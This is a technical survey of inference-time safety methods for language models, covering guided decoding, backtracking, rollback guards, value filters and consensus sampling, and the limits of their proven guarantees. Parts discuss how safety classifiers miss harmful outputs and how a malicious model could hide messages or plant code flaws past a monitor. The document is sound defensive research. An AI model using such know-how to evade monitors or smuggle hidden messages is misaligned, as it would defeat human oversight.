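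Rare, severe failures affect a win rate even less than they affect an average reward. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen N is close to optimal if the goal is for the returned response to beat a fresh draft as often as possible. They argue that this is often a more natural goal than a high average reward, since people usually judge responses by comparing them. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward relies on a few improbable responses with extreme values, which barely change a win rate. This is a serious drawback for safety, because a response with instructions for making a weapon counts as one lost comparison, just as a clumsily worded response does.

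Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed the effect directly in a study of best-of-n for simulated robots. At each step, a model proposed several movements, and a verifier predicted their results and chose one. The researchers added errors to the verifier's predictions and left the simulated world unchanged. In one analysis, the system discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe and chose the most useful of the rest. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, the number of actually unsafe decisions rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule based on the verifier's predictions could have removed them, since all of them were predicted to be safe.

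Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, while a perfect verifier would have reduced it to 4.5%. But some groups of tasks became more dangerous. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier that exaggerated the arm's response to commands, violations rose from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 candidates. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because the effect was strong there, and each figure comes from only 50 runs. Soft best-of-n reduced violations at 75 candidates for all three kinds of error, but no single temperature was best in every case.

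The best number of drafts also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is harmful, that the guide always gives such responses its highest score, and that the true value of every other response equals its percentile. If a harmful response is merely worthless, the best number of drafts is about 100. If it does 100 times as much damage as the best response does good, the best number is 9. At 1,000 times the damage it is 2, and at 10,000 times it is 1, so the system should not use the guide to choose at all. A developer would have to find the harmful responses first to discover this. A random sample of 1,000 labelled responses would contain none of them about 90% of the time, and HedgeTune would then find no peak and set the number of drafts as high as possible.

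## How small errors build up when the classifier guides every token

Best-of-n uses the classifier's score once per draft, but guided decoding uses it at every token, so a 400-token response depends on 400 separate adjustments. Errors too small to matter in any one adjustment can add up and change the whole response.

### A 10% error in the three-letter example

In the earlier three-letter example, the base model writes *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and only strings without a *c* are safe. With an exact guide, the next letter is *a* or *b* with probability one half each. Suppose the guide's score is 10% too high for every safe partial string that ends in *a*, and correct for all others. The reweighted chances of *a*, *b* and *c* are then in the ratio 1.1 to 1 to 0, so guided decoding chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

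Nobody would notice the error in a short string. Over 400 letters, the exact guide produces an average of 200 a's, with a standard deviation of 10, and the faulty guide produces an average of about 209.5. Over 10,000 letters, the faulty guide produces an average of 238 extra a's, while the standard deviation is only 50. The number of extra a's grows in proportion to the length of the string, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

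| Length | Extra a's on average | Standard deviation | Total variation distance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2,500 | 60 | 25 | 0.77 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 | 11.3 |

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 400 letters, for example, the probability of at least 205 a's rises from 33% to 69%. Rohatgi and colleagues, who devised the example, prove that for relative error ε and length H, the distance from the target is at least a constant times ε√H, until it nears its maximum of 1.

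If every classifier score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, every next-token probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the right one. Each token then adds at most 2 × (ln(1 + ε))² to the KL divergence between the guided distribution and the one that exact scores would produce. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them after H tokens is at most √H × ln(1 + ε), so for a fixed ε this bound grows with the square root of the output's length.

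The string never contains a c, however long it gets. A string with a c has a true value of zero, so a score within 10% of that value must also be zero. An error bound stated as a ratio therefore rules out false passes by assumption, and the faulty guide reduces fidelity to the base model, not safety. In a real system, the letter a might correspond to a formal tone or a habit of adding disclaimers that the guide scores slightly too high.

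False passes build up faster. Suppose the guide scores only the newest letter and gives c a thousandth of the score of a or b. Guided decoding then writes a c about once in 2,000 letters. A 400-letter string has an 18% chance of containing at least one c, and a 10,000-letter string has a 99% chance. A reliable check of the finished string would catch these cases, but token-level guidance alone would not.

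Rohatgi and colleagues prove that drift stays bounded if an imperfect guide is *consistent*, meaning that its score for a partial text equals the average of its scores for all the one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The faulty guide isn't consistent, because when it gives a string ending in b a score of v, its scores for the three extensions average 1.05v. A consistent guide is the exact value function for a slightly different goal, so its error doesn't multiply from token to token. With errors of up to 10%, it stays within 0.19 nats of the target at any length.

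One way to get consistency is to train a second language model and compute the score from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. The more common approach, training a classifier to predict the results of rollouts, does not guarantee consistency.

### A guide that is one token late

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the guide does not steer the base model. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. They set the strength of the tilt so that each additional 1 multiplies a string's weight by e, about 2.72. The ideal sampler then writes a 1 with probability 0.73.

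The guide scores each partial string with the exact value of that string with its last digit removed. Every score is within a factor of 1.9 of the true value, but strings that differ only in their last digit get the same score, so the guide has no effect on which digit is chosen. The output has the same distribution as the base model's, with 50% ones, and its KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per digit, or 48 nats for 400 digits.

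The guide's next score shows whether the last digit was a good choice, but by then ordinary guided decoding can no longer change that digit.

A trained guide can be late in the same way if some positions in a text are harder to judge than others. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the model writes blocks of four or five digits. The last digit of each block is 0 if the digits before it contain an even number of ones, and a string is correct if every block ends in 0. The earlier digits therefore determine whether a block will be correct, but to predict this from them, the guide must work out whether the number of ones is even, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. Once the last digit is written, the guide only has to check whether it is 0.

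The guides learned the easy positions first. While a guide has learned only those positions, token-level guidance gets each block right by chance half of the time, so it completes ten blocks without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts. Letting the sampler erase digits reduced the time needed to find a correct string, and the advantage grew with the string's length.

A safety classifier may face a similar problem. The sentence that commits a response to answering a dangerous question can look harmless, and the harm may be obvious only a few sentences later.

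### Letting the sampler erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats generation as a random walk over partial texts, where each move adds a token or erases the last one. The moves get these weights:

- for adding a token, the base model's probability of that token times the guide's score for the extended text;
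- for erasing the last token, the guide's score for the current text.

The algorithm divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities, then uses them to draw a move. In the version the proofs cover, it also stays where it is half the time, as a technical device.

Ordinary guided decoding uses only the first kind of weight. The second kind corrects the guide's mistakes, because a score that makes the walk too likely to enter a text also makes it too likely to leave. In the three-letter example, the faulty guide still adds *a* more often than *b*, but away from the ends of the string, the walk erases the last letter 51.2% of the time if it is an *a* and 48.8% of the time if it is a *b*. In the example with the late guide, the walk erases a zero 65% of the time and a one 41% of the time, so the late information now has an effect.

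In the long run, the two effects cancel exactly, and the walk spends time at each complete text in proportion to the base model's probability of that text multiplied by that text's final score. If the final scores are right, the complete texts it visits follow the target distribution. Errors in the scores of partial texts change only how much time the walk spends at partial texts.

The idea comes from a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling. The main theorem for VGB makes two assumptions about the prompt in question:

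1. The system knows the exact score of every complete text.
2. The guide's score for every partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value.

VGB can return complete texts whose distribution is as close to the target as the developer wants. This takes a number of steps proportional to H² × (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the error ε affects the running time but not the final accuracy.

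For safety, the first assumption means that the classifier judges finished responses perfectly. Plain rejection sampling is also exact under that assumption, so VGB improves speed, not safety. VGB helps most when safe responses are so rare that redrawing would take exponentially long. When the base model is already mostly safe, redrawing a 200-token response takes little more than 200 tokens, whereas H² is 40,000.

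With an exact guide, the walk is as likely to erase a token as to add one, so it needs about H² steps to travel a distance of H. It may also stop at an unfinished text. The theorem guarantees a complete text only with probability 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so restarting until the walk produces one raises the total to about H³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a simple change brings the total back to about H², which may be the limit for algorithms of this kind.

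### When the guide is accurate only on average

A trained guide's estimates are unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the true value for every partial text. A second theorem requires only that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, each average at most 1 + ε over texts from the target distribution. It doesn't require exact final scores.

The conclusion is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a response from the target is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely under VGB than under the target. For 100 tokens (H = 100), an error of 10% (ε = 0.1) and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000. The proven bound on the number of steps also grows with the fifth power of the response length.

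Under this guarantee, VGB can still find the good responses, but the harmful ones are not limited. When the target contains only safe responses, an average over it includes no harmful texts, so a guide could meet the condition and still wrongly pass many harmful ones. The output therefore needs a separate check. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest drawing several responses with VGB and returning the best, but that again requires a reliable final score.

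They also show that several more familiar measures of accuracy, including absolute error, are not enough. Suppose that only one string of 100 binary digits is acceptable, and the guide gives a score of zero to every partial string of up to 50 digits. The true values for those partial strings are at most 2⁻⁵⁰, so the guide's absolute error on them is less than 10⁻¹⁵. But the sampler has to pick the first 50 digits without any guidance.

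A low relative error averaged over the base model's own texts is not enough either. If the target differs greatly from the base model, the texts that matter are too rare to affect the average. Developers normally train guides on the base model's rollouts and measure this kind of average error, so a low training error does not establish the condition that the theorem needs.

### Tests of VGB

In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of correctly nested, mostly square brackets. They then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly, and trained a guide on 10,000 of its attempts. The samplers had no exact check on finished strings, so the guide's false passes could affect the result. The table covers 3,000 completions for each method.

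| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-level guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

VGB reduced the share of invalid strings from 42% to 7% with the same guide, but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each token was even more accurate, but it kept returning the same few answers. In the momentum version, the walk tends to continue in its current direction, which saves most of the steps.

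These figures come from a single opening. A second comparison covered 12 openings, and this time the samplers had an exact final check. Judging by where the opening brackets fell, VGB matched the target distribution better than token-level guidance on all 12. It needed fewer steps than redrawing whole strings on 10 of them, by a factor of at most about 2.3. The momentum version matched the target no better than token-level guidance.

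The bracket task also shows why erasing can help before a text is finished. For one opening, the first fatal mistake most often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the guide's average score fell quickly soon afterwards.

The results with a pretrained language model are more modest. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote short test cases for a Python function, and every sampler had access to an exact final check. VGB came closer than token-level guidance to the target distribution of test-case lengths, with an error of 70 instead of 92. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on their variety. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the guide read the model's internal state only at the latest token instead of averaging it over all the tokens so far.

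None of these tests involved harmful content or responses longer than a few dozen tokens. The tested version of VGB also stops at the first complete text it reaches, which Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the output.

### Rollback in a safety system

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler form of erasing on safety. The system keeps the most recent tokens, for example 40, in a buffer hidden from the user. A guard model checks the text each time the base model writes another half buffer of tokens. If it judges the text unsafe, the system deletes the whole buffer and writes it again, up to a fixed number of times.

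The new attempt can be an ordinary redraw, or the system can change how the model writes. In the version that Hu and colleagues recommend, the model first writes a criticism of its own answer, beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", which stays in the response. For instance, when asked how to make a walkway slippery, the model began a list of methods, inserted an apology partway through the first one and went on to explain how to make a walkway safer.

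The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a safety evaluation dataset, with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. One comparison method was *contrastive decoding*, which subtracts a multiple of an uncensored copy's score for each token from the model's own score. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Flagged as harmful | Quality |
|---|---|---|
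| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55% | 0.01% |
| Contrastive decoding only after a rollback | 4.57% | 49.6% |
| Rollback and ordinary redraw | 10.06% | 58.3% |
| Rollback and self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0% |

At the strongest contrastive setting, applying the adjustment at every token ruined the responses, including those that had needed no correction. Applying it at the same strength only where the guard raised an alarm avoided most of that damage and also reduced the harm rate. Adjusting fewer tokens leaves fewer places where errors can build up.

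Rollback with ordinary redrawing lowered the rate of flagged responses only slightly, from 12.3% with no intervention to 10.1%. When Hu and colleagues used the self-criticism method with a short buffer and raised the limit on attempts to as many as 28, the rate levelled off at around 4.5%. Larger buffers with a single attempt reduced it to about 1%, but quality declined gradually as interventions increased.

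A guard that flags mistakes late would explain this pattern. If a mistake began 50 tokens before the guard flagged it, deleting 20 tokens leaves it in place, and every new attempt continues from it. If the buffer covered the whole response, ordinary redrawing would become rejection sampling, which can discard any mistake but makes the user wait for the complete text.

These harm rates are weak evidence about false passes, because the same classifier triggers the rollbacks and rates the final responses for harm. Any harmful response it misses counts as a success. The remaining 4.5% are responses that the classifier flags but the system still outputs, because it continues with the unsafe text when it runs out of attempts. For this reason, Hu and colleagues state that the system offers no absolute guarantee of safety, and they suggest that it refuse at that point instead. Refusing would bring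 the measured rate close to zero, but it would not reduce the number of harmful responses that the classifier misses.

### An accurate classifier can still steer badly

VGB and rollback are designed to repair the effects of a guide's errors. Results on image generation show that training a classifier to be more accurate, in the usual sense, may not be enough to prevent them.

*Diffusion models* generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Classifier guidance* steers the model towards a chosen kind of image, such as a handwritten 7. At each step, it adds a push along the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for "7", which is the direction that raises that log-probability fastest. Developers usually train the classifier to minimise *cross-entropy*, a loss that depends on the predicted probabilities but not on their gradients.

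Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that the loss can get as close as possible to its minimum while the guidance stays wrong. Their construction multiplies the true probability of the label by a small ripple,

1 + sin(n × x)/n,

where x is one coordinate of the image. As n increases, the ripple becomes lower and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. But it also becomes narrower, so its slope remains as steep as before. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the probabilities still converge and the error in the slope grows without limit.

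In a 50-dimensional simulation of the first case, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities about 10,000-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the guidance stayed at about 0.343. In the second case, this error rose from about 4 to 300.

The theorem's positive half also requires smoothness, meaning that the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probabilities stay within the same limits as those of the true log-probabilities. If the KL divergence is then ε², the mean squared guidance error in d dimensions is at most of order d × ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sahu and colleagues prove that this dependence on ε cannot be improved in general. Even for a smooth classifier, guaranteeing an error 100 times smaller therefore requires a KL divergence about 10,000 times smaller. They acknowledge that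 typical deep networks may not meet some of the smoothness conditions.

An experiment on images of handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. It compared two classifiers that had the same layers but different activation functions, which were smooth in one and had sharp corners in the other. Their accuracy on noisy images was 86.7% and 86.1%, and their cross-entropy was 0.4013 and 0.4018. When the smooth one guided the diffusion model, a separate classifier recognised more of the resulting images as the intended digit.

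The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete and a score has no slope between one word and another. The closest equivalent to the slope is the comparison between candidates for the next token. Multiplying all the candidates' scores by the same number changes nothing, so token-level guidance depends entirely on the ratios between the scores. The late guide's scores were roughly the right size, but their ratios contained no information. A hard threshold is less sensitive to such errors, because all that matters is which side of the threshold a score falls on.

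A developer who wants to use a guide at every token should therefore test it on pairs of next tokens after the same beginning, as well as on whole texts. These tests need many rollouts when the differences are small. Telling a 50% chance of a safe ending from a 52% chance takes about 5,000 rollouts from each candidate. By the calculation for the three-letter example, repeated differences of that size are enough to change a long response.

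## Which guarantees have been proved, and what each one assumes

A guide that does well in tests can still steer a long response badly, so test accuracy alone is not a guarantee. Several groups have proved limits on harm, or on needless changes to safe responses, under stated assumptions. Most of these assumptions concern the guide, for example that its scores are exact. Two of the methods use other language models instead of a harm classifier.

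### A safety budget that can run out

In InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, a cost model assigns a cost for harm to each piece of text as the base model writes it, and the system subtracts that cost from a budget of 10. If three successive sentences cost 3, 5 and 4, the remaining budget falls to 7, then 2, then −2. The system tracks the remaining budget along with the prompt and the text so far. A response that uses up the budget incurs an infinite penalty.

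The optimal rule for choosing tokens is guaranteed to keep every response within budget if its average penalty is finite. Going over budget carries an infinite penalty, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would make the average infinite.

The theorem requires the optimal rule to have a finite average penalty, which is an easy condition to meet. A fixed refusal that the cost model scores as harmless has a finite penalty on every prompt, so the optimal rule must have one too. Finding the optimal rule is harder. InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches. It samples several continuations, uses a small network called a critic to predict which will end within budget and how useful they will be, and continues from the most promising ones. The critic can be wrong, and the samples may not include a safe continuation. The theorem covers neither failure. In tests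 of InferenceGuard with Alpaca-7B, about 9% of responses went over budget.

The running budget helped the search. Ji and colleagues report that methods using a weighted penalty for harm often kept average harm reasonable but let some responses exceed the budget. ARGS stayed safe mainly by giving very short answers. It chooses one token at a time, so it cannot recover once the budget is used up, whereas a search over longer blocks can discard a draft that exceeds the budget.

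Both the theorem and the reported safety rates define harm by the cost model. If the cost model gives "Make sure it never barks again" a cost of zero, that response is within budget and counts as safe.

### A minimum value for every token

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, removes every token whose value is below a threshold c. With the true value function, each response keeps a probability of at least c of ending safely, and filtering never makes a prompt's responses less safe on average. The proof uses the fact that the value of a text is the average of the values of its one-token extensions. If that average is at least c, removing the extensions below c cannot lower it. Applying this step backwards from the end of the response gives the result for the whole text.

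With true values and a yes-or-no definition of safety, the filter does much better than this. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful. The filter also checks the last token, so any threshold above zero blocks every harmful response. It never runs out of allowed tokens partway through a response, because a text with a value of at least c always has an extension with a value of at least c. In the dog example, a threshold of 0.3 lets "Put" through and then removes the poison. The weaker limit applies when the safety of a finished response is uncertain, for instance because judges disagree.

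A developer therefore needs a high threshold only because the values used in practice are estimates. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate them from the base model's internal state, using safety labels from Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on three safety datasets by comparing its average score over the last quarter of each response with a cutoff of 0.5. It missed 24% of harmful responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, 31% on HH-RLHF and 41% on BeaverTails. With this many misses, the check on the last token cannot rule out harm.

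The program also departs from the theorem when no candidate passes. It draws up to 40 candidates for each token, and if all of them fail, it uses the one with the highest score. The rate of this fallback was low at most settings but reached about 70% at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF. Refusing at that point would prevent the program from using a token that scored below the threshold.

### How often the filter changes a safe response

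A higher threshold also disturbs more responses that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with true values,

share of safe responses that the filter changes ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

The proof follows a response as the base model writes it. After each token, let S be the probability of the text so far among harmful responses, divided by its probability among safe ones. Before the first token S is 1. By Bayes' rule, if the text so far has value V,

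S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p),

so S is high when the value is low.

Among safe responses, S is a *martingale*, which means that its expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. To calculate that expectation, we multiply each possible new ratio by the next token's probability among safe responses. This cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves the token probabilities among harmful responses, which sum to one. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/m chance of ever holding m coins. The value falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the bound is one divided by that number. Ville's inequality limits the chance that S ever rises that high, so the bound doesn't grow with the length of the response.

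With c = 0.1 and a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time, the bound is 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. If the base model answers safely only 10% of the time, the bound is 1/9 × 9, or 100%, which provides no guarantee.

| Base model safe | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 11.1% | no limit |
| 50% | 11.1% | no limit | no limit |
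| 10% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The bound can be exact. In the dog example, a threshold just above 0.5 removes "Put" and with it the harmless note, which makes up one ninth of the safe responses. The bound at that threshold is also one ninth.

Averaging over prompts hides what happens on the difficult ones. The theorem weights each prompt by how many safe responses it contributes, so the factor (1 − p)/p becomes the overall harmful share divided by the overall safe share. Suppose the base model is safe 99% of the time on 95% of prompts and 10% of the time on the difficult 5%. At c = 0.1 the average bound is only 0.6%, but the filter could still change every safe response to the difficult prompts.

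### Does a hard threshold tolerate errors better?

Einbinder and colleagues argue that filtering is less sensitive to errors than an exponential tilt, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(value/β). Any error in a token's value changes the tilt, but it changes the filter only if it moves that value across the threshold.

Each method has a proved worst-case limit on how far estimation errors can shift the distribution at a single token, assuming that no estimate is off by more than η. For the tilt, the total variation distance between the distributions with true and estimated values is at most tanh(η/(2β)). With η = 0.1, that is 0.24 at β = 0.2 and 0.01 at β = 5. For the filter, the limit depends on how much probability lies on tokens within η of the threshold. If there are no such tokens, the errors have no effect. If 90% of the probability lies above the threshold, including 10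 percentage points within η of it, and none lies just below, the distance can reach 0.11. If every token is within η of the threshold, it can reach 1. The filter is therefore more robust than the tilt only when little probability lies on tokens near the threshold.

In an experiment, random noise was added to the value estimates, and the filter was compared with controlled decoding, which uses the tilt. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated harmless. In the noisy columns, the noise is as large as the normal variation in the scores.

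| Dataset | Base model | Filter | Filter, noisy | Tilt | Tilt, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Across all noise levels, the filter had the higher rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it was already ahead without noise, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, noise lowered the filter's rate by 8.5 percentage points without lowering the tilt's. The tilt was also very weak at the chosen setting, equivalent to β = 5. It could raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most 22%, so the noise had little steering to disrupt. The filter was safer at these settings, but the experiment is poor evidence that it is less sensitive to errors.

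### Setting the threshold from data

With estimated values, S may no longer be a martingale, and the bound on needless changes can fail. Einbinder and colleagues restore the bound with conformal risk control. They collect responses from the base model, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest score each receives at any token. The filter would change a response exactly when this score is below the threshold.

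Suppose a developer has 860 safe responses and is willing to change at most 5% of safe responses. The rule sets the threshold at the 43rd-lowest of the 860 recorded scores. If a new safe response comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 43/861, or just under 5%. This holds even if the guide is inaccurate.

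It does require the new safe responses to be exchangeable with the calibration ones. Suppose the developer calibrates on general conversation and then opens the system to nurses, whose questions often call for safe answers that mention overdoses. If the guide gives such answers lower scores, the filter may change far more than 5% of them. An update to the base model can cause the same problem. In Kotte's tests, most transferred thresholds missed their target, which suggests that the problem is serious in practice.

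The guarantee limits how often the guide changes safe responses, but not how often it lets harmful ones through. With a limit of 5%, a guide that scored responses at random would satisfy the guarantee by changing about 5% of safe responses and about 5% of harmful ones. In the experiments, that limit gave almost no safety benefit.

| Limit on changed safe responses | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails |
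|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 65% | 96% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 95% |

The clear improvements came at settings that allow the filter to change nearly half or more of all safe responses. These changes are often small, and the filtered responses stayed closer to the base model's than the other methods' responses did. The other methods changed every response. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the rates may leave out errors that the judge and the guide share. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of 280 responses.

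The filter's changes can also make a response worse. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history. With the filter, the wording changed partway through the refusal, and the response then began to describe how a Molotov cocktail is made.

A developer could instead calibrate on harmful responses, which would bound how often the filter leaves a harmful response unchanged. The replacement text could still be unsafe, because the base model writes it after the filter intervenes.

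### A price for average harm

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, is designed to find the best distribution among those whose average harm is within a set limit. The best distribution is the one with the highest average helpfulness minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. For a given weight λ on harm, the solution is the base model tilted by the score helpfulness − λ × harm. Average harm under this tilt never rises as λ increases, because it falls at a rate equal to the average variance of harm within prompts, divided by β. A binary search can therefore find the λ at which average harm just meets the limit.

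Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a frank answer, with helpfulness 1 and harm 1, or a cautious one, with helpfulness 0.5 and harm 0. Let β be 0.1. With no penalty on harm, the tilted model gives the frank answer 99.3% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, the two answers are equally likely, and with a penalty of 0.79, the frank one appears about 5% of the time. If the limit on average harm is 0.05, the right penalty is therefore about 0.79.

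The theorem requires bounded scores and at least one distribution with average harm strictly below the limit. The result applies to future users only if the calibration prompts resemble theirs. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating the penalty weight on random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values, but they don't analyse how much protection this adds.

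They describe the price as exact for methods that choose among complete responses, such as best-of-n, and as a heuristic for token-level methods. But the theorem strictly applies to the tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approximates. Ordinary best-of-n can produce a different average harm at the same price.

Another theorem bounds the error in the weight on harm when the developer has only a limited number of calibration prompts and responses, but the bound is too loose to use. If helpfulness and harm lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers weights up to 2, the part of the bound that accounts for limited responses per prompt drops below 0.1 only with about 670 billion responses per prompt. The calibrated weights worked well in experiments with far fewer responses, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

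### Agreement between several models

A classifier can't catch every kind of harm by reading the output. A model could hide a secret message in an image or plant a security flaw in a long program in ways that no inspection can reliably detect. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that several models give to the same response. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm works as follows:

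1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, refuse to answer.

With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm always accepts a response to which all three assign a probability of 0.001. If a malicious model assigns it 0.5 and the two safe models each assign it 0.001, the algorithm accepts it only 0.6% of the time.

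The theorem guarantees that, for any set of harmful responses, the probability of returning one is at most R times the set's average probability under the s safest models. In each round, the probability of drawing and accepting a particular response is the average of its s smallest probabilities across the models. This can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models, whatever probabilities the others assign. Adding these probabilities over the harmful responses and the R rounds gives the bound. If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of planting a flaw and R is 10, the chance of returning a flawed program is at most one in 100,000.

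This bounds the total probability of harm, which Emde and colleagues' cap on individual responses does not. The developer doesn't have to define harm in advance. But the bound depends on how the safe models behave on the given prompt, so it gives no protection against a prompt that makes every model produce harmful output.

The same argument limits what a malicious model can communicate. Its influence is equivalent to choosing one of R drafts by the safe models, or a refusal, which gives it R + 1 options. With R = 15, it has 16 options and can convey at most four bits of information per response, though these bits can add up over repeated use.

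### The cost of disagreement

Consensus sampling answers only when the models overlap. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that with three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of a refusal is at most 0.9 to the power R, where R is the number of rounds. This bound is 35% for 10 rounds. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average.

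Overlap can shrink quickly as texts get longer. Suppose that at each position both safe models choose between the same two words, one with probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other with 40% and 60%. Their overlap is 0.8 for one word but only about 0.004 for 200 words. If a malicious third model gives no probability to their responses, the developer could then have to allow more than 2,000 rounds to keep refusals below 1%. The method suits short answers, such as yes or no, much better.

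Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B. One of three sources hid a 20-digit number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It refused 37% of the time with one round and never with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. For that setup, the theory predicts refusal rates of 50% with one round and 6% with four, roughly what the test found. The test confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how often independently developed models would agree.

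*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never refuses. After R rejections, it takes the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the models that rate it most likely. Its proven limit on harm is

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where Z is the chance of accepting a response in one round and ρ is the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the refusal rate of the original algorithm, which was 72% in the paper's main tests. The second term is small there only if ρ is small, and the paper doesn't prove a limit on ρ.

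The tests used simulated malicious models and counted a response as safe if it came from a safe model. By that measure, the safe rate rose from 20% with the original algorithm to 83% with the variant. Most of the gain came from the variant answering requests that the original refused. The share of requests that ended with a response from a malicious model also rose, from about 8% to 17%. When the malicious models worked together, that share rose from about 16% to 32%.

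### Staying close to a trusted model

He and colleagues designed Anchored Decoding to prevent the copying of books. It uses a small trusted model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the large model's among those whose KL divergence from the trusted model's is within a set limit. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, and the program adjusts the weights until the divergence is within the limit.

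Suppose the next word of a famous novel has a probability of 99% under the large model and 1% under the trusted one, and the models otherwise agree. The word's probability can rise to about 8% with an allowance of 0.1 nats, and to 50% with 1.6 nats.

The theorem guarantees that the whole response's KL divergence from the trusted model stays within the budget on every prompt. The method also reduces the budget at the start if some words in the prompt are much more likely under the large model, which suggests that the large model has memorised the source. This matters because most of the copying began near the start of a response.

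Like any KL budget, this one gives only weak protection against rare events. He and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which no response can be more than exp(budget) times as likely as it is under the trusted model. The table shows what each version guarantees in two cases. In the first, the unwanted text is a 200-token passage that has probability e⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the trusted model (an average of 3 nats per token). In the second, it is a kind of harmful advice that the trusted model gives once in 10,000 responses.

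| Budget for the response | Passage, KL version | Passage, strict version | Harm, KL version | Harm, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 nats | 0.9% | almost 0 | 57% | 1% |
| 20 nats | 3.4% | almost 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 400 nats | 67% | almost 0 | no limit | no limit |

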